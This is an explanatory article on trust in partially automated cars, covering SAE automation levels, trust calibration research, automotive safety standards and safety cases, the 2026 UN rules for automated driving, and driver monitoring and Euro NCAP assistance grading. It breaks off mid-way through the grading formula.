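# Trust in partially automated vehicles: safety standards, the evidence on trust, and what carries over to AI assistants

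## Levels of driving automation and the meaning of trust

Partially automated cars steer and control their speed for long stretches of a trip while a person in the driver's seat supervises constantly. Driverless cars, such as the robotaxis that carry paying passengers in several cities, have no human driver on board, and their passengers do not need to pay attention to the driving. Researchers who study trust in automation ask whether people's confidence in these systems matches what the systems can do. A person can err by looking away from a system that needs watching or by avoiding one that drives well.

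Engineers and regulators sort these systems on a scale from Level 0 to Level 5. SAE International, an association of automotive and aerospace engineers that writes technical standards, first issued the scale in 2014 as J3016. The current edition, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), kept the six levels of the previous edition, as Open Road Law Blog noted in *SAE updates J3016 standard for automated driving systems with more clarity* (2021).

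The scale rests on what SAE calls the dynamic driving task, meaning everything a driver does in real time: steering, speeding up and braking, watching the surroundings and responding to them, planning manoeuvres, signalling. Choosing the destination and the route falls outside it. A system's level depends on how much of this task it performs continuously, and on who performs the "fallback", the response when the system fails or reaches its limits. The previous edition, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2018), divides the work like this:

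| Level and SAE's name | Steering and speed | Watching the road and responding | Acting when the system fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver |
| 1, driver assistance | Driver and system share | Driver | Driver |
| 2, partial driving automation | System | Driver | Driver |
| 3, conditional driving automation | System | System | Person, on request |
| 4, high driving automation | System | System | System |
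| 5, full driving automation | System | System | System |

Level 2 systems steer and control speed at the same time while the driver supervises. Outside the SAE standard, people mostly call them "driver assistance". SAE reserves the term "automated driving system" (ADS) for Levels 3 to 5.

### One motorway trip

Suppose a woman commutes by motorway, driving for forty minutes from one ramp to another. On the way she comes across a crash scene, a radar sensor in her car fails, and a tie rod (part of the steering linkage) breaks.

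At Level 0 the driver does all the driving, even if the car has automatic emergency braking, because a system that steps in only for a moment doesn't change her job. Adaptive cruise control, which holds a gap to the car ahead, makes it Level 1, but the driver still steers.

At Level 2, the system keeps the car in its lane and at a set distance from the vehicle ahead. The driver's hands may be idle, but she must watch the road because, under SAE's definition, there are some events a Level 2 system cannot recognise or respond to. The car may approach a crash scene without warning her, so she has to notice it and brake. If the radar fails, she must take over immediately.

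At Level 3 the driver may stop watching the road. When the system reaches the crash scene and can't handle it, it issues a request to intervene and keeps driving for at least several seconds while she looks up and takes the wheel. If the radar fails, it does the same and slows the car during the handover. If the tie rod breaks, there may be no request, but SAE still expects her to feel the car pull to one side and act. SAE calls this being "receptive" and distinguishes it from monitoring, just as someone can hear a fire alarm without having been monitoring it. So she can read her mail but can't sleep. If she fails to respond for long enough, the car may brake to a stop in its own lane as a last resort, as described in iTeh Standards' *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, the international counterpart of the SAE text.

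At Level 4 she is a passenger, even in the driver's seat. The system may prompt her at the crash scene, but if she sleeps through the prompt, it must bring the car to a "minimal risk condition" on its own, for instance by stopping on the shoulder with the hazard lights on. It also alerts her before the ramp at the end of the motorway, and if she doesn't wake, it stops somewhere safe, which makes her late for work. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language version of the levels, separates trips on which you must drive if prompted "in order to maintain safety" from trips on which you must do so only to reach your destination.

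A Level 5 system can drive anywhere and in any weather, except in conditions that would also stop a human driver, such as flooded roads or white-out snow. Kommersant's *Классификация беспилотных авто по SAE* reports that no system had reached Level 5 by early 2026 and lists the robotaxis of Alphabet's Waymo at Level 4.

A car's level describes the role its automation is designed to perform, not how well it performs it, so the level alone is not a reason to trust the car. SAE stresses in the 2018 edition that manufacturers assign levels according to design intent, and that no set of tests could establish a level conclusively. A commuter who dozes off at Level 3 is therefore still expected to take over, and a Level 4 prototype is still Level 4 with a test driver on board. SAE also says that the levels are categories and not ranks, so Level 4 isn't "better" than Level 2, and "Level 2.5" has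 no meaning.

### Operational design domain, and why a good Level 2 car is still not a driverless one

A full description of a system gives both its level and its operational design domain, which is the set of roads, speeds, weather, hours and other conditions the maker designed it for. Every level except 5 has a limited domain, and it can be very small. Airport shuttles on closed tracks have run at Level 4 for decades. SAE points out that a Level 3 system that can handle open roads and bad weather is harder to engineer than such a shuttle. According to S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026), Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot, a Level 3 system, worked for a time only in good weather, on approved German motorways and at up to 60 km/h.

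Responsibility for keeping the system within its domain also changes with the level. In SAE's scheme, an automated driving system lets a person switch it on only inside its domain, and a Level 3 system must detect when it is about to leave that domain and warn the user in time. At Level 2, the driver decides whether it is appropriate to switch the system on. She therefore needs to know its domain, which is hard for someone who has just rented the car.

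Suppose the commuter's Level 2 car drives well for months and she never has to correct it. This doesn't show that the car could drive safely without her, because the record belongs to the system and an attentive driver together. A driver who brakes early or nudges the wheel can keep a system failure from becoming a crash, and often nobody records it. Those months also haven't tested whether the system can detect its own failures or bring the car to a safe stop alone. A driverless car must do both every time, but a Level 2 system isn't designed to do either. If the system meets an event it can't recognise once in 50,000 miles, that may be tolerable while she is watching, but it could well be fatal if she isn't.

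A high-performing Level 2 system and a Level 3 system "may appear to be the same" to the average driver, according to design guidance from NHTSA, the American road safety regulator, quoted in *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (Mukherjee, Kumar and Cabrera, 2026). S&P Global, however, says the manufacturer is liable from Level 3 upwards. Under UN rules described in Vezess's *Érdekes döntést hozott az ENSZ, a magyar autósokat is érintheti* (2026), a Level 2 system may start to change lanes or overtake by itself, but the driver is still responsible for the consequences.

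The manufacturer chooses the level, and the same software could carry either label, but the label determines whether anyone is supposed to be watching when the system meets an event it doesn't recognise. The manufacturer designs the rest of the car accordingly. Confusion is also likely to grow, because the supervised cars that feel most automated are becoming more common. S&P Global reports that BMW is dropping its Level 3 system from the revised 7 Series and expects Mercedes-Benz to do the same in its flagship cars, citing high cost and weak demand, while hands-free systems sold as "Level 2+", which still need a supervisor, spread.

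### Trust, reliance, acceptance, trustworthiness

Most of this research starts from the definition of trust in John Lee and Katrina See's 2004 paper *Trust in automation*. Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues paraphrase it in *How Much Trust is Enough* (2026) as the belief that an agent will help achieve one's goals amid uncertainty and vulnerability. The commuter trusts her car in this sense when she expects it to hold its lane through a wet bend at 110 km/h. She would not need to trust it if she could check every steering correction before it happened, or if a wrong one had no bad consequences.

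Trust in this sense is an attitude, while reliance is behaviour, such as a driver looking down at her phone in a bend. Trust influences reliance but doesn't determine it. She may trust the system and steer anyway because she enjoys it, or distrust it and let it steer because she is exhausted.

Acceptance is a willingness to buy an automated vehicle, ride in it or allow it on the streets. Someone who votes to allow robotaxis in their city but would never ride in one accepts them without relying on them. Trustworthiness is a property of the car, not the person. A system that holds its lane in wet bends is trustworthy in that respect even if every owner has switched it off.

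Surveys often measure what Beltrão and colleagues call trust propensity, people's general inclination to trust a technology before they have used it. Answers from people who have never sat in a driverless car mostly reflect this propensity. Beltrão and colleagues treat it as a baseline for later interactions and say that how far it translates into behaviour remains uncertain.

Two words for reliance gone wrong come from Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley, who in 1997 distinguished misuse of automation, relying on it when one shouldn't, from disuse, neglecting it when it would help. A Chinese court supplied a grim case of misuse, reported by 中国经济网 in *【忠阳车评】智能辅助驾驶不是自动驾驶* (2026): a driver had set his car's assisted cruise to 110 km/h and was looking at his phone when it hit and killed a man who had stopped to rescue someone from an overturned van. For disuse, think of a passenger who turns down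 a robotaxi that is safer than the tired friend who drives her home instead. (Disuse only costs something if the machine really is the better option.)

Misuse often comes from too much trust and disuse from too little, but not always. A driver can know exactly what the system can't do and still pick up the phone. Mukherjee and colleagues cite interviews with 103 users of Tesla's assistance systems, in which some knowingly broke the rules of use and others hadn't understood the limits. Better information would help only those who hadn't understood.

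### Calibration, and an objection to how researchers measure it

Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do in the situation at hand. Overtrust is trust above what the system's performance supports, and undertrust is trust below it. If the commuter trusts her Level 2 car equally on a clear motorway and in a construction zone with three sets of lane markings, her trust may be right on average but too low on the motorway and too high in the construction zone.

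It follows that more trust isn't always better, and Beltrão and colleagues build this into a questionnaire. Across two studies, one on police facial recognition and one on biometric payment, 938 people rated their trust on a seven-step scale. The researchers propose reading the top answer, "I trust it completely", as a possible sign of overtrust. That is reasonable as a warning sign, but it can't define overtrust, because plenty of people trust lifts completely and are right to. Whether an answer is too high depends on the machine, which the questionnaire doesn't measure, and Beltrão and colleagues also want the scores read in context.

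Benk and Sokol (2026) raise a more awkward objection in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*. They argue that calibrated trust and appropriate reliance are different concepts, but that researchers measure them in largely the same way. A typical study makes an AI tool more or less trustworthy, counts how often people follow its advice, and reports the result as a finding about trust without having observed the attitude itself. Benk and Sokol write about AI decision aids and present an argument, not new data, but the point also applies to cars. A driver may keep her hands on the wheel because she distrusts the system or because the car beeps when she lets go. Someone may take a robotaxi late at night because he trusts it or because he has no other way home. Glances, takeovers and rides taken are therefore evidence about reliance, and they are evidence about trust only if there is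 some further reason to connect the two.

They also object that calibration presupposes a known and stable standard of correctness, which many real decisions lack. Driving seems to meet this condition better than most of the tasks they have in mind, since collisions are unambiguous and can be counted per mile. The objection still partly applies, because the maker can change the software overnight, leaving the driver with trust that was justified by the old version's performance.

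### Demonstrated capability

To judge whether trust in a car is too high or too low, we have to compare it with what the car can do. We know that only through evidence, so we compare trust with demonstrated capability, which is performance shown by evidence that others can check, within the conditions in which the evidence was gathered. This definition needs three qualifications.

Whether a person's trust in a car is reasonable depends partly on what the maker has shown her of its performance. A company may have logs from millions of miles of driving that convince its own engineers, while a regulator has seen only a summary and the public only an advertisement. If a car's record is excellent but a person can't check it, her distrust is reasonable given her evidence, even though it is miscalibrated to the car's actual performance.

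Conditions matter because a driving record doesn't cover places where the car never drove. Good performance on dry, mapped city streets is weak evidence of how the car would handle mountain roads in snow. Supervision is also one of these conditions, so a record built up under it doesn't show much about how the system would perform alone.

Statistical certainty about rare events also takes more data than intuition suggests. Suppose human drivers have one fatal crash per 100 million miles, and an automated fleet drives 100 million miles on the same roads without any. If fatal crashes occur independently at a constant rate, a fleet exactly as dangerous as the human drivers would have no fatal crashes over that distance with probability e⁻¹, or about 37%. The fleet would need roughly 300 million miles without a fatal crash to bring that probability below 5%, since e⁻³ is just under 0.05. Minor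 crashes are far more common, so evidence about them builds up much faster. A fleet can therefore have shown convincingly that it has fewer injury crashes than human drivers while it is still uncertain whether it causes fewer deaths.

Trust may lag behind demonstrated capability in some cases and run ahead of it in others, depending on the car, the person and the evidence that person has seen. Waymo's crash record, set beside the distrust that many people express towards driverless cars, makes the popular claim that trust lags plausible. The inattention of some drivers who use Level 2 assistance suggests that their trust, or at least their reliance, has run ahead. But a gap between capability and trust is only a lag if capability came first and trust follows as the evidence spreads, which a single survey can't establish.

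## Safety arguments: the standards for automated driving systems

The decision to allow driverless cars on public roads comes long before they have driven the hundreds of millions of miles needed to compare death rates. It therefore has to rest largely on an argument about what could go wrong, what the company has done about it and why the remaining risk is acceptable. Engineers have written standards for making such arguments, and in June 2026 a UN forum adopted rules built around them.

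### A pedestrian behind a parked van

Four engineering standards are relevant to the following example of a hazard. A Level 4 car with nobody on board is driving down a city street when a man walks out from in front of a delivery van stopped at the kerb and into the car's lane.

ISO 26262, which the International Organization for Standardization first published in 2011 and revised in 2018, covers hazards caused by malfunctions in a car's electrical or electronic systems. Engineers list the ways a function could fail and rate each one for severity (how badly it could hurt someone), exposure (how often the car is in the relevant situation) and controllability (how likely the people involved are to avert the harm). The ratings determine an "automotive safety integrity level" from A to D, with D the strictest. Suppose the camera's processor in a driverless car freezes and keeps delivering an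 image from a second ago, before a pedestrian appeared ahead. The pedestrian could die, the car drives on streets with pedestrians all day, and there is no driver to brake, so engineers would probably rate this failure D. They might then add a monitor that detects the stale image and a second sensing system that can stop the car without the camera.

An automated car can be dangerous even when nothing is broken. Suppose its cameras and lidar (a laser scanner) work exactly as specified, but they can't see through a van, and the planning software treats any space they can't see as empty. ISO 26262 is of little help here. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers this kind of hazard under the name "safety of the intended functionality". Engineers look for insufficiencies in the design and for the conditions that trigger them, such as low sun behind the van, or a man carrying a box so large that the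 software doesn't classify him as a person. They then change the design, perhaps so that the car slows down beside anything that could hide someone, or they narrow the operational design domain. Testing known hazardous scenarios is comparatively easy. Engineers must also search for unknown ones and argue that few enough remain.

Which of these two standards covers a hazard depends on whether the system meets its specification. A lidar that detects a person at only 40 metres has a fault if the specification says 60, but if the specification says 40 and the car needs 60, the design is insufficient. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) divides hazards in the same way, into "functional safety", which concerns malfunctions, and "operational safety", which concerns missed detections, fog, glare and foreseeable mistakes by passengers or other road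 users.

A company could apply both ISO standards carefully and still overlook something that neither team is responsible for. UL 4600, which the American safety organisation UL first published in 2020, covers products that operate without human supervision. It requires the company to write a safety case, a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence that the product is acceptably safe for a stated use. The standard gives long lists of topics that the safety case must address or give a reason for leaving out, but it doesn't prescribe sensors or set a maximum crash rate. For the van, an assessor might ask who cleans the lidar, whether the test pedestrians included children and wheelchair users, and how the company would find out that people step out from behind vans more often than it assumed.

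ISO/TS 5083 (2025) is a technical specification, which is less settled than a full ISO standard. It covers Levels 3 and 4 and connects design, verification (whether the engineers built what they specified) and validation (whether what they specified is safe enough on real streets). In the example, engineers following it would trace the rule "slow down beside parked vans" from the original hazard through the software to simulations, track tests and road trials of the whole car. They might then discover that the perception team had tested on tall vans and the planning team on low ones.

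These standards are not themselves legally binding, but regulators can cite them. The UN forum's draft guidance lists standards for reference. GlobalAutoRegs, a site that summarises UN documents on vehicle rules, records a proposal to confirm two Chinese national standards in that list, one on functional safety and one on the safety of the intended functionality.

### A small safety case

Here is a toy safety case for the same hazard, with invented numbers. The company's top claim is that in a certain district its car poses no unreasonable risk to people who step out from behind parked vehicles. Four sub-claims support it:

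- The car recognises parked vehicles that could hide a person. The evidence is a test on thousands of recorded street scenes, which people outside the software team labelled.
- It passes such vehicles at no more than 40 km/h, and from that speed it can stop within 20 metres. The evidence is a series of braking tests on a track.
- People who step out come into view when the car is at least 20 metres away. The evidence is video from the district's streets.
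- If a sensor or a brake circuit fails, the car detects the failure and still stops safely. The evidence is a set of tests in which engineers cause such failures on purpose.

The second sub-claim is simple to check. A car travelling at speed v that reacts after time t and then brakes at rate a needs a distance of vt + v²/2a to stop. At 40 km/h (11.1 m/s), with a reaction time of half a second and braking at 7 m/s², the car needs 5.6 + 8.8 = 14.4 metres, so it stops more than five metres short of the man.

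On a road made slippery by rain, the car may brake at only 4 m/s², which increases the stopping distance to 5.6 + 15.4 = 21 metres. The track results are still correct, but they came from a dry track, so they no longer support the top claim. Safety engineers call a condition like this a defeater. The company can repair the argument by capping the speed at 30 km/h on wet roads, which reduces the distance to about 13 metres, or by taking rain out of the operational design domain.

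The third sub-claim is harder to defend because it depends on how people behave, not on the car. It is false as worded if a child runs out 10 metres ahead, and even on a dry road the car would hit her at about 28 km/h. No speed above walking pace rules this out entirely. So the company has to claim instead that such cases are rare enough, and say how rare that is. It also has to keep counting them once the cars are in service. If people come into view closer than 20 metres much more often than the video suggested, the safety case has failed, even if nobody has been hurt yet. This is an advantage over a certificate, because a regulator can see from the written argument which observations should change its mind.

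### What the UN forum adopted

The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29) is the UN body in which governments agree on technical rules for vehicles. On 24 June 2026 it adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems and amended around ninety existing regulations so they can apply to cars without a steering wheel or pedals, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The two new texts, Global Technical Regulation No. 26 and UN Regulation No. 185, share a technical foundation but belong to different treaties. They cover Level 3 and above. They exclude assisted systems, which have their own rules, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self driving cars*.

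*A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, by the law firm Sidley, describes the draft global technical regulation. Under the draft, a manufacturer must run a safety management system, a set of company procedures for finding and controlling risk from development until long after sale, with periodic internal and external audits. It must test in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and show that its simulations are credible, since engineers would learn very little about the vehicle from a simulated pedestrian who always walks at the same speed. The results go into a safety case. Once the cars are on the road, the manufacturer must monitor them, investigate safety-relevant events and report those events to the authorities.

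Each car must also carry a data storage system that records what the automation did. The EU's 2022 rule, for example, requires the car to log the start and end of emergency manoeuvres, collisions, system failures and stops in a minimal risk condition, each with the position, the software version and a time accurate to within one second. A car at 40 km/h covers 11 metres in one second, so investigators would also need the more finely timed data from a conventional crash recorder to establish how fast the car reacted.

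Sidley found no quantitative performance requirement in the draft. The draft requires, for example, that "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision", but it sets no permitted number of collisions per million miles and no distance within which the car must stop for a pedestrian. The omission was deliberate. According to the meeting reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told WP.29 in March that the texts rely more on safety management, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria.

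That choice is reasonable because a shuttle on a campus and a robotaxi in a dense city face different hazards, and a company that knows the test in advance can tune its car to pass it. But it makes approval less informative to outsiders, since two approved cars may have met different targets, chosen by different companies for different streets. A passenger who trusts a car because an authority approved it is trusting that authority's judgement of a safety argument she will probably never read.

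### When the rules take effect

UN Regulation No. 185 is still a draft. It falls under a 1958 treaty through which countries approve vehicle types and recognise each other's approvals. In a notice dated 30 July 2026, the United Nations (2026) told the parties to the treaty that it had received the draft two days earlier. The draft will count as adopted, and enter into force the same day, unless more than one-fifth of the parties register their disagreement within six months of the notice. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported that the regulation would probably enter into force in about a month, which is wrong for Regulation No. 185.

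Countries can object until 30 January 2027, and the regulation cannot bind anyone before then. Government representatives at WP.29 adopted the text in June, but under the treaty the regulation counts as adopted only after the objection period ends. A blocking minority looks unlikely, since the EU, Japan and the United Kingdom all backed the rules. Any country can still stay out by giving notice that it disagrees with the regulation or does not intend to apply it from 30 January 2027.

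Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a 1998 treaty whose parties include the United States, China and Canada. It needs no such waiting period, but it has much less effect by itself: Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes such regulations as non-binding templates. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), each party is expected to start a domestic process to incorporate all or part of the text, and a party that decides it can't must explain why to WP.29 in writing. China's representative told the drafting body in January that China was preparing a national regulation based on the draft, with additional and more detailed provisions.

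The texts are also still changing. The working party under WP.29 that drafted them sent a guidance document to the forum's November 2026 session. An earlier draft of the guidance, described in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), explains and illustrates the requirements without adding obligations. GlobalAutoRegs also records that Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council have proposed amendments to clarify how a car hands control back to a person. Under one proposal, the car should abandon the handover and bring itself to a minimal risk condition if the person isn't suitably engaged when the time for the handover runs out.

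### The competent and careful human driver

Regulation 185 requires an automated system to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, rather than setting a numerical threshold. UN News and Connected Automated Driving both shortened this to a "competent" driver. Leaving out "careful" matters because avoiding the hidden pedestrian depends mostly on the driver having been careful enough to slow down before the man appears, and less on being competent enough to brake quickly when he does.

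The guidance allows both of the main ways to apply the standard. In a reference-driver approach, engineers build a model of a driver, from a formula or from data about real drivers, and check whether the automated car does at least as well in the same situation. In a behaviour-based approach, they specify what a competent and careful driver should do, such as slow down beside parked vans, and check whether the car does it.

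The choice can decide whether a car passes. Suppose an automated car drives past the van at 50 km/h and the man comes into view 20 metres ahead. With the half-second reaction time from the toy safety case, the car brakes hard but still hits him at about 11 km/h. The reference driver, with the same speed and brakes but a more human reaction time of 1.2 seconds, hits him at more than 40 km/h. The automated car does far better than the human in that comparison. But a driver who had slowed to 30 km/h before reaching the van would have stopped about five metres short of him, even with the slower reaction time. An engineer who judges the behaviour would fail the car for its speed past the van, and I think the engineer is clearly right.

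A defender of the reference-driver approach can reply that the comparison driver was badly built, and that one modelled on careful people would have slowed down too. That is fair, but the dispute then becomes which data to use. Crash statistics for a whole population include drunk, sleepy and distracted drivers, so a car can be much safer than average and still less safe than a careful driver. The statistics also don't record which drivers were being careful. Behaviour lists have a different weakness. They describe good human driving, but an automated car may fail in ways no human would, such as not recognising a man because of the box he is carrying, so it could do everything on the list and still crash too often.

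The United Kingdom proposed the two approaches on 31 May 2026 (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, 2026). A revised wording, also in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, leaves the choice more open. It treats the human driver as a general concept and doesn't presume that any one approach is better. Manufacturers may combine approaches and should take care in selecting and interpreting data on driver populations. They must explain how they apply the concept and account for national differences. It is sensible to use behaviour to determine how the car should approach the van and a reference driver to test how well it reacts once the man appears, but the proposed wording doesn't require manufacturers to use both.

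### Europe, Britain and the United States

| Regime | Who decides before the car is sold or used | Safety standard |
|---|---|---|
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | A national approval authority | No more risk than a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | The government, which authorises each self-driving vehicle or type | Principles aimed at the safety of careful and competent human drivers or better |
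| United States, federal level | The manufacturer, which certifies its own vehicle | Existing vehicle safety standards, none of them specific to automated driving |

The EU's rule, in its original 2022 form, covers fully automated vehicles in a predefined area, on a fixed route between two points, or in automated parking. It requires the system to show anticipatory behaviour towards "obstructed vulnerable road users" as well as visible ones. It also sets some numerical limits. For example, a vehicle carrying standing passengers should normally keep its combined horizontal acceleration to 2.4 m/s². But the manufacturer defines its own acceptance criteria for the overall risk, taking into account accident data and the performance of "competently and carefully driven manual vehicles" where such data exist. The approval authority then assesses the manufacturer's documentation and the tests. Even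 after approval, member states keep the right to regulate where and how the vehicles operate. The Commission has since amended the rule, and the current consolidated version dates from 24 March 2026.

Britain's Act adds an authorisation step to ordinary vehicle approval. A vehicle must be able to travel safely and legally without a person monitoring it, and a company, the "authorised self-driving entity", must take responsibility for how it drives. The government must write a statement of safety principles that aims to make these vehicles as safe as careful and competent drivers and to improve road safety in Great Britain overall. Meeting the first aim doesn't guarantee the second, because a fleet of robotaxis might drive as well as careful people and still make the roads more dangerous if its passengers would otherwise have taken the bus. The Act also makes it an offence for a company to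 withhold safety information or give false information, which is especially important when most of the evidence comes from the company. The government has planned to bring the full scheme into operation in the second half of 2027.

In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet the federal safety standards, and NHTSA can investigate defects and order recalls. Sidley sees an obstacle to adopting the UN approach there, because federal law requires these standards to be specific and objective, and a safety case is neither in the legal sense. The firm thinks the United States will almost certainly not turn the UN text into regulation, though the text may still influence American regulators. No federal rule requires a safety case, but NHTSA is working on voluntary guidance. On 31 July 2026 it asked for comments on possible chapters, including one on safety cases and one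 on safety management systems, with comments open until the end of July 2027.

### The company writes its own safety case

All of these regimes except the American one rely on a safety argument made by the company, which wants to conclude that its car is safe. The company picks the operational design domain, the scenarios, the acceptance criteria and, under the UN rules, the way to compare its car with a careful human driver. It also knows far more about the car than any reviewer does. A team that sets out to show that a product is safe tends to find evidence that it is.

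A safety case has failed before in aviation. The Royal Air Force had one for its Nimrod patrol aircraft when a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006 and all fourteen people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that the people preparing the safety case had largely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway and had missed serious hazards as a result. He also found that the independent adviser had not done its job properly.

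Defenders of safety cases usually answer with independent assessment. UL 4600 requires it, and under Regulation 185 a government authority reviews the case and can ask for demonstrations or further tests. This helps, since an outsider could expose the flaw in the toy safety case by asking whether the braking tests took place on a wet track. But the outsider needs to know what to check. A British paper of September 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, found requirements in Regulation 185 with no provision for assessing them, and assessment provisions with no corresponding requirement. Another paper, from the United Kingdom and its vehicle approval agency, considers approving an automated driving system separately from the car it goes into. Authorities would then not have to assess the same system repeatedly, but according to the paper, suppliers and carmakers might withhold information and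 legal responsibility might become unclear.

The software may also be hard to review. Some companies now use "end-to-end" systems, in which a single AI model does everything from interpreting the camera images to choosing the manoeuvre. Japan's paper for the UN drafting group raised concerns about limited visibility into decisions, poor reproducibility and difficulty in finding the causes of accidents. In the toy safety case, recognising the van and slowing down beside it are separate sub-claims with separate evidence. If one model does both, an assessor can still test whether the car slows down, but may not be able to establish why, or whether it would do so for a van of a different colour.

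Mutual recognition is a further difficulty because, under Regulation 185, a country may accept a car that another country's authority has approved. Switzerland asked whether certain competence requirements for approval authorities also applied to the receiving country, and the United Kingdom replied that they applied only to the authority granting approval. The quality of the review then depends on that authority.

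Auditors of the safety management system examine the company as well as the individual safety argument. They can find out whether engineers who report a problem get an answer, and whether anybody follows up near misses. The risk is that they check only paperwork. One set of proposed edits to the UN guidance would replace "effective communication channels" with a phrase about the existence of channels, and a sentence about actively developing competence with one about having training plans. The proposers wanted to streamline the text, and guidance can't alter the regulation's own requirements, but it is much easier to audit whether a channel exists than whether anyone uses it.

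Monitoring is the best of the three replies, because data from real streets don't depend on the company's assumptions. If people step out closer to the car than the safety case allowed for, the data will eventually show it. But this evidence arrives after the public has taken the risk, and serious crashes are rare, so regulators would like to use earlier warning signs. A paper that the European Commission submitted in October 2026 reports tests of two such signs on American recordings of ordinary drivers, with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, the distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 at separating crashes from normal driving, and time to collision scored 0.832. These are good results for human drivers, but automated cars may crash for other reasons, and the distance to the vehicle ahead gives no warning of a man hidden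 behind a van.

The company also collects most of the monitoring data, but the EU's definition of in-service monitoring includes "data from other sources" as well as the manufacturer's own. Police reports, insurance claims and hospital records can reveal a crash that the company missed or played down, though they will rarely reveal a near miss.

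## Tests and ratings for cars that need a supervising driver

The UN's new rules for automated driving don't cover Level 2 cars, although far more people drive one than have ever ridden in a robotaxi. In China, 70% of new passenger cars in 2026 have had combined driver assistance, the Chinese term for Level 2, according to Hunan Today's *China Issues Mandatory Standard for Combined Driver Assistance Systems* (2026). The safety of a Level 2 car depends on both the system and the driver, so regulators and testing organisations check how well the system drives and how well the car keeps the driver watching the road.

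### How a car checks on its driver

Suppose the commuter sets her Level 2 car to 110 km/h, then picks up her phone to read a message. Whether the car reacts depends on what it measures.

Many cars check for the driver's hands with a torque sensor in the steering, which measures the slight twist from a hand resting on the wheel. If the sensor measures no twist for several seconds, the car treats the wheel as unattended. A driver who holds the wheel very lightly on a straight road may therefore get a needless warning, and a driver who has hung a weight on the rim may get no warning even with both hands in her lap. Other cars have a touch sensor in the rim, which responds to the electrical properties of a hand. It works without any twist of the wheel and is harder to fool with a simple weight. Neither sensor can detect that a driver with one hand on the wheel is reading a phone in the other.

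That requires a camera pointed at her face, usually an infrared one so that it works at night. Software estimates where her head and eyes are pointing. Euro NCAP, Europe's best-known consumer programme for car safety, distinguishes two kinds of movement in its test rules, the *Assisted Driving Highway & Interurban Assist Systems Protocol* (2026). In "owl" movements the driver turns her head, and in "lizard" movements mostly her eyes move. A lizard glance at a phone in her lap is harder to detect. Some sunglasses block infrared light, and low sun can spoil the image. The EV Report noted that when Euro NCAP tested BMW's iX3 in 2026, the car's monitor reliably detected fatigue but was less sensitive to brief visual distraction. No camera measures attention itself, and the commuter can look straight at the road while thinking about a meeting.

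Once the car classifies the driver as inattentive, it typically shows a message, then adds a sound or a vibration, and then makes the warning more insistent. If she still doesn't respond, the car should treat her as unable to, perhaps because she has fainted. It keeps steering and comes to a controlled stop. Stopping in a motorway lane is dangerous too, so Euro NCAP gives extra points to a car that can first move to a slower lane.

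Some cars then lock the driver out, so she can't use the assistance again for a while, often for the rest of the trip. Without a lock-out, she could look up briefly at each warning and then go back to her phone for the whole trip. A lock-out does take assistance away from someone who is already driving badly, and a distracted driver may be worse off without lane centring than with it. But it also gives most drivers who know about it a reason to put their phones down.

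### Watching the road and being ready to take over

*UN Regulation No 171* (2024), from UNECE, the UN commission that hosts the vehicle forum, sets the conditions for approving Level 2 systems, which it calls "driver control assistance systems". It entered into force on 22 September 2024. According to *New UN regulation paves the way for the roll out*, by ERTICO, a European partnership for transport technology, drivers must keep their hands on the wheel and the car must monitor whether they are looking at the road, with alarms after five seconds if they aren't. At 110 km/h, a car covers about 150 metres in that time. The regulation also requires manufacturers to have a strategy for teaching drivers what the system can do, so that they don't overestimate it.

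The requirement to hold the wheel may not last. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the UN's working group on driver assistance proposed in April 2026 that cars be allowed not to ask drivers to hold the wheel on motorway-like roads at up to 130 km/h. A related proposal, in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026), would let the system start manoeuvres by itself away from motorways. It would also require stronger monitoring of driver disengagement and reporting by manufacturers. The stronger monitoring is a sensible condition for the other changes. A driver whose hands are off the wheel needs longer to act, and the car can no longer use her grip as a second sign that she is awake, so it has to rely almost entirely on the camera.

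UN Regulation 157, which entered into force in 2021, covers Level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways. The driver may look away from the road, but the system checks that she is in her seat with her belt fastened. It also checks for signs that she is available, such as blinking, deliberate movements or use of the controls. When the system nears its limits, or can't confirm that she is available, it signals her to take over. It normally gives her at least ten seconds to do so before it starts to stop the car.

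A Level 3 monitor doesn't need to warn the commuter if she reads her email for a minute, as long as she could stop and take over the driving. The same monitor would be badly inadequate in a Level 2 car, because nobody would be watching the road while she read.

### How Euro NCAP grades assistance

Meeting a regulation earns a car approval, not a grade. Euro NCAP has evaluated assistance systems since 2018, and it now gives them grades, which it publishes separately from its star ratings, as Euro NCAP's *Assisted Driving gradings* explains. A car can earn up to 100 points for each of three things:

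- Vehicle assistance is how well the system drives. It covers keeping to speed limits, following and stopping for other vehicles, and holding the lane through bends.
- Driver engagement covers the system's name and marketing, the display of what the system is doing, driver monitoring, and how well the steering cooperates with a driver who turns the wheel.
- Safety backup covers what happens when something goes wrong, such as a blocked sensor, an unresponsive driver or an imminent collision.

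Euro NCAP doesn't simply add them up. It first takes the lower of the scores for assistance and engagement and calls it "assistance competence":

assistance competence = min(vehicle assistance, driver engagement)

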